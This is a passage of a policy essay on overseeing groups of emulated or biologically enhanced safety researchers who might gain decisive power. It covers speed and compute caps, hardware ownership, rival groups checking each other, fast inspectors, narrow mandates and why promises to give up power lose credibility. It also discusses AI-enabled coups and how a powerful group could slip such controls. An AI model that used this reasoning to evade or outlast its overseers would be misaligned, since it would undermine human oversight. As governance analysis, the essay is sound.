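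Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, counted this speed as an advantage because a project four years ahead of its rivals could have 4,000 subjective years to design careful safety measures. But the project would also experience 4,000 years between elections held four years apart.

People make worse decisions when they have to hurry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the last hundred years of history happen in ten. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. Officials in a dispute with fast emulations would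 be under similar pressure.

Overseers would also have to keep up with the volume of work. Suppose each of the 1,000 fast emulations in the twenty-researcher example writes one page per subjective day. Together they produce 100,000 pages every calendar day, enough to occupy 500 reviewers who each read 200 pages a day. The slower project, with 20,000 minds at five times normal speed, produces the same amount. A cap on speed gives overseers more time to react, but only a cap on total computing reduces the amount they have to read.

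Both caps give up part of the benefit. If the 1,000 emulations slowed from 100 times normal speed to five times, each would live through two and a half years in six months instead of 50 years. The project might do better to run them at full speed for one day a week and pause them for the other six. Each review would cover 100 days of thinking, just over 70 reviewers could read everything, and each emulation would still get about seven years in six months. These caps could work even on a group that knew far more than its overseers, provided the overseers still controlled the machines. They would be hard to keep in place if AI companies were racing ahead, so they depend heavily on a halt.

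### Who owns the machines

Whoever owns the computers can enforce a cap. An H100 chip draws up to about 700 watts, so by the 2026 memo's figures the chips for twenty emulations would need 140 to 560 megawatts, as much as a sizeable power station produces. The electricity company, the government and the data centre's owner could each stop the group alone.

Limiting the hardware does not by itself limit how fast each emulation runs. According to *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book about a society of emulations, the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed. A data centre that can run 1,000 minds at 100 times normal speed could therefore run 100 minds at 1,000 times normal speed. The owner could not tell which the group was doing from its electricity use alone.

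Ownership also restrains the group less as its software improves. If each emulation needed a thousandth as much hardware, it would run on 10 to 40 chips, and all twenty researchers could fit in a server room. Governments would then have to monitor far more computers to keep the same control. The owner might also not want to switch the group off if the group earned it money or gave it advice it relied on.

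The owner's power would also be dangerous to the emulations. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) defines extreme vulnerability as needing something that only one person can supply and is free to withhold. Emulated people would be vulnerable in this way to whoever ran their hardware. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's suggestion that they should own that hardware, or have legal protection for it, because it is in a sense their body. Such a right would be sensible for an ordinary emulated citizen, but giving it to a group that might gain decisive power would remove one of the main restraints on that group.

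Chomanski prefers to let emulations pay competing agencies for protection, or choose which country to belong to, so that they can leave an abusive host. But hosts might compete for this group's business by restraining it less. A better compromise might be to spread the group across data centres with different owners. Each owner could pause the part it hosts for a day, but would need a court's approval for a longer pause. No single owner could then imprison or take command of the whole group.

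### Several groups at once

Several enhanced groups with different loyalties could check one another. A project might divide its twenty researchers into four groups of five, each answering to a different government. Each group could examine the others' claims about alignment, which ordinary officials could not. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a few people could use AI to seize a country, makes a similar argument for having several AI projects. Projects of similar ability can monitor each other's systems, but if one is far ahead, nobody else knows enough to check its work.

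The groups would have to stay at nearly the same stage, since even a month's head start would give a fast group years of extra thinking. Their sponsors would need to start them at about the same time, or agree in advance to pause any group that got ahead until the others caught up. An authority that controlled chips under an AI halt could enforce this, but rival governments acting alone would each want their own group to lead.

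Open research would help keep any one group from getting far ahead of the others. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend developing emulation openly. They think openness would make it safer if computers can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if computers are deeply insecure. They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more emulations would then exist at the start.

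Rival groups might still cooperate against everyone else. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn that better coordination among small organizations can weaken coordination across society, as when companies form a cartel and resist regulation. Four groups of emulations might have more in common with one another than with their sponsors, including a wish for more hardware. A balance of power among the groups would protect each from the others, but it would protect the public only if at least one group stayed loyal to the public.

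### Inspectors who can keep up

The inspectors on Shulman's joint teams would be emulations running as fast as the people they watched, which would avoid the delay between reviews. Shulman proposes running each team inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering and lets them all examine the same incoming information. To protect privacy, Bostrom and Shulman suggest an inspector that has full access, reports only whether anyone is breaking the law, and then discards its memories of the inspection.

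The inspection teams need emulations from outside the group, so if there were only one group, governments would have to scan some inspectors before it started work. Governments would also have to decide what happens after an alarm. If officials took twelve hours to respond, a group running at 100 times normal speed would experience 50 days in that time, so the inspectors would need the authority to pause the group first and explain afterward. A mistaken pause would delay the work by only a few hours, and the paused emulations would not notice it.

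It is less clear whether ordinary minds could inspect much better ones. Bostrom and Shulman discuss this problem for "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement between parties who distrust each other. The parties could build one together, but this fails if one side cannot find flaws the other has hidden. Or the less capable side could build it and the more capable side could inspect it, but this fails if the less capable side cannot build a good enough one.

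By the same reasoning, the public should choose and train the inspectors, and the group should only check that the inspectors are fair. This could work well for emulations of ordinary researchers, because the inspectors could be as intelligent as the emulations. If the researchers were far more intelligent than the inspectors, the inspectors could still count the running copies, but they might not notice a flaw in a theory of alignment.

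### Narrow mandates

A government could restrict the group to alignment work. Salamon suggested giving emulations carefully defined roles. She compared this to the panopticon, a prison designed so that guards can watch every inmate, and acknowledged that moral objections might prevent it.

A mandate limits what the group is allowed to do more than what it is able to do. Alignment researchers would learn a lot about deception and manipulation, because they have to study how an AI might use them. Forethought argues that governments should supervise an automated factory according to what it could produce, regardless of what its owners intend to make. Governments could apply the same principle to the group by limiting its direct control over the world. The group would produce papers, proofs and designs, while other people ran the experiments, hired staff and decided whether to build anything.

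This would slow the research, because every experiment would have to wait for outsiders. But the group would also need those outsiders' cooperation to turn an idea into power. This arrangement would not protect officials from bad advice, so it works best when they can ask a second enhanced group the same question.

If the group became a superorganism, threatening individual members would not make it keep to its mandate. Bostrom and Shulman suggest aiming penalties at the group's goals or at whoever created it. A funder who stood to lose a fortune if the group broke its mandate would have a good reason to supervise it.

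### Promises to give up power

The group might promise to publish its results, disband when it finished or hand back any power it gained. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem with such promises with the example of a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim. The victim sincerely promises not to go to the police, but nothing will stop her from going once she is free. The kidnapper therefore cannot rely on her word, and both are worse off.

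A decisively powerful group would be in the victim's position after her release. Suppose it would gain V by breaking its promise and keeping its power, and lose P as a penalty. If it cared only about its own advantage, it would keep the promise when P was larger than V. While the group is weak, courts and governments can make P large. Once nobody can punish it, P is zero, and even a small V would be reason enough to break the promise. The group would then keep its word only out of goodwill, which outsiders cannot observe.

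The group cannot solve this by being sincere, because an insincere group would make the same promise. Suppose outsiders think there is an 80% chance that the group is sincere. Hearing the promise should leave their estimate at 80%. If the group also made a sacrifice that every sincere group would make but only a quarter of insincere groups would, their estimate should rise to about 94%. Even then, they would have learned only about the group's present intentions, and decades might pass before its members had to keep the promise.

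Promises are more credible if the group keeps them bit by bit. A group that publishes its work every week cannot withdraw what it has already released, and each release helps others catch up. If some results are too dangerous to publish, the group could deposit them with several governments. Promises to disband and hand back power are less credible because the group would have to keep them at the end, when it was strongest. Someone would also have to be able to take the power back. It would be safer for other people to keep that power from the start.

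Technology might eventually make promises easier to enforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that two countries could verifiably program their automated armies to obey a treaty. It warns that such commitments could last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret them. But Bostrom and Shulman think many AIs built to enforce treaties would need at least human-level intelligence, so a halt on advanced AI would probably prevent anyone from building them. The group and its overseers would then have to rely on older methods, such as courts and shared control of the machines.

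### Safeguards from work on AI-enabled coups

Many of the measures Forethought recommends against AI-enabled coups would also apply to an enhanced group, but some assume that the workers are software without the rights of people.

| Safeguard for AI systems | Emulated researchers | Biologically enhanced researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Train systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup | The project can choose and instruct people but cannot train obedience into them | The same |
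| Audit systems and their training data for secret loyalties | Examiners can test a saved copy, with consent, but have no complete record of the person's upbringing | Examiners can only interview people and check their records |
| Tell outsiders what the systems can do and how they use computing | Carries over almost unchanged | Applies to budgets, experiments and results |
| Share access to capabilities | Several institutions can put questions to the group | Researchers can work for different institutions |
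| Divide authority and give outsiders a veto | Carries over, if outsiders can respond fast enough | Carries over |

The audits change most. For AI systems, Forethought wants auditors to see the model's inner workings, its training data and preferably the code that produced it. It also recommends recording a digital fingerprint of the finished model, so that people can later check whether anyone has altered it. A fingerprint would work for a stored brain scan but not for a running emulation, because learning would change the emulation even if nobody tampered with it.

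Shared access is easier to arrange. Forethought proposes letting the public use most strategic advice from AI, while several government bodies supervise military work. An enhanced group could similarly be required to answer questions from the opposition as well as the government, and from more than one country, which would stop a single leader from having it as a private adviser. Forethought also proposes giving transparency reports to legislators from every major party and protecting whistleblowers. Whistleblower protections would be valuable here because a researcher can decide to report a crime without anyone having trained her to.

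In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of Forethought said she expects AI to let people stage a coup without needing many others to cooperate. Enhanced researchers, unlike obedient software, could refuse to help, but a thousand copies made from twenty people would be a weaker check than a thousand different people.

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards. It still expects them to help, because a leader acting alone cannot cancel government oversight, and other powerful people would resist losing information or influence. Measures that impose little burden are also harder to argue against. Above all, many people might seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. This matters especially for safety researchers, who may never have planned to rule anyone. The safeguards could keep the group from reaching a position where it would be tempted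 to seize power, but they would do little to stop a group already in that position.

People are most likely to agree to such limits before they know who will be ahead. Any government might fear that a rival would get the first enhanced group, so each has a reason to accept rules that would also bind its own group. A government that already has the first group has much less reason to agree.

### What emulated people could claim in return

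Emulated researchers would have claims of their own against some of these restraints. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that a suffering emulation is as bad as a suffering human and that, when in doubt, it is better to assume emulated people deserve rights. Bostrom and Shulman say that an AI able to give informed consent should not have to work without it. They add that consent is not always enough, because one unusually compliant person could make copies that become an enormous exploited underclass.

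Pausing, copying and inspecting people therefore each need a separate justification. A Gizmodo report on Sandberg's views raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to live in real time so that it can take part in ordinary society. A speed cap could respect such a right, which would not entitle anyone to run 100 times faster. A long pause would be much more serious, because someone paused for five years would feel no time pass but would find her children five years older.

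Before their scans, the volunteers could agree to short pauses and regular inspections, with a court to hear complaints. They should also be able to resign, but running one retired emulation at normal speed would cost about $35 million to $140 million a year at the 2026 memo's prices, so a project would have to set aside a lot of money. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the early states of AI systems so that society can compensate them once it is safe. A project could offer to store retired emulations until hardware was cheaper, but for anyone with an ageing family, that would be a poor substitute for continuing to run.

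Treating the group well might also make it safer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that giving digital beings more freedom could make a takeover easier, because they would start with more power. But more freedom could also give them less reason to deceive people or seize control. Researchers who can resign, own property and win a case in court have less to gain from rebelling, so a project should not assume that every right it grants them reduces security.

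### Enhancement at ordinary speed

Biologically enhanced people would live at the same speed as their overseers, so they would experience only a week between weekly reviews, unlike emulations run at high speed. They would also pay taxes, work for employers who could dismiss them, and face prison if they broke the law. Overseers could not pause them as they could an emulation, but would have much less need to.

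Legislators would also have years to learn from experience. They could study the first enhanced people, regulate the clinics and help other countries or social groups get the same treatment. Reprogenetics would give institutions about a human lifetime to adapt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that institutions usually take that long to learn by trial and error, which is partly why rapid change is dangerous.

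The enhanced group's arguments would be no easier to judge if the group were slow. A brilliant adviser who worked slowly could still mislead a minister. But the minister could take a month to consult other experts, and in later years could ask enhanced people from other backgrounds.

The bigger danger may be that the group gains power too gradually for anyone to object. Hadshar expects AI to concentrate power partly through wealth and public confusion, without needing an open coup. Enhanced researchers might similarly spend thirty years founding companies and advising governments without breaking a law. Existing rules on monopolies and conflicts of interest would help, as would fixed terms for advisers. A ten-year limit would apply to enhanced advisers too, unless legislators exempted them because they seemed too useful to lose.
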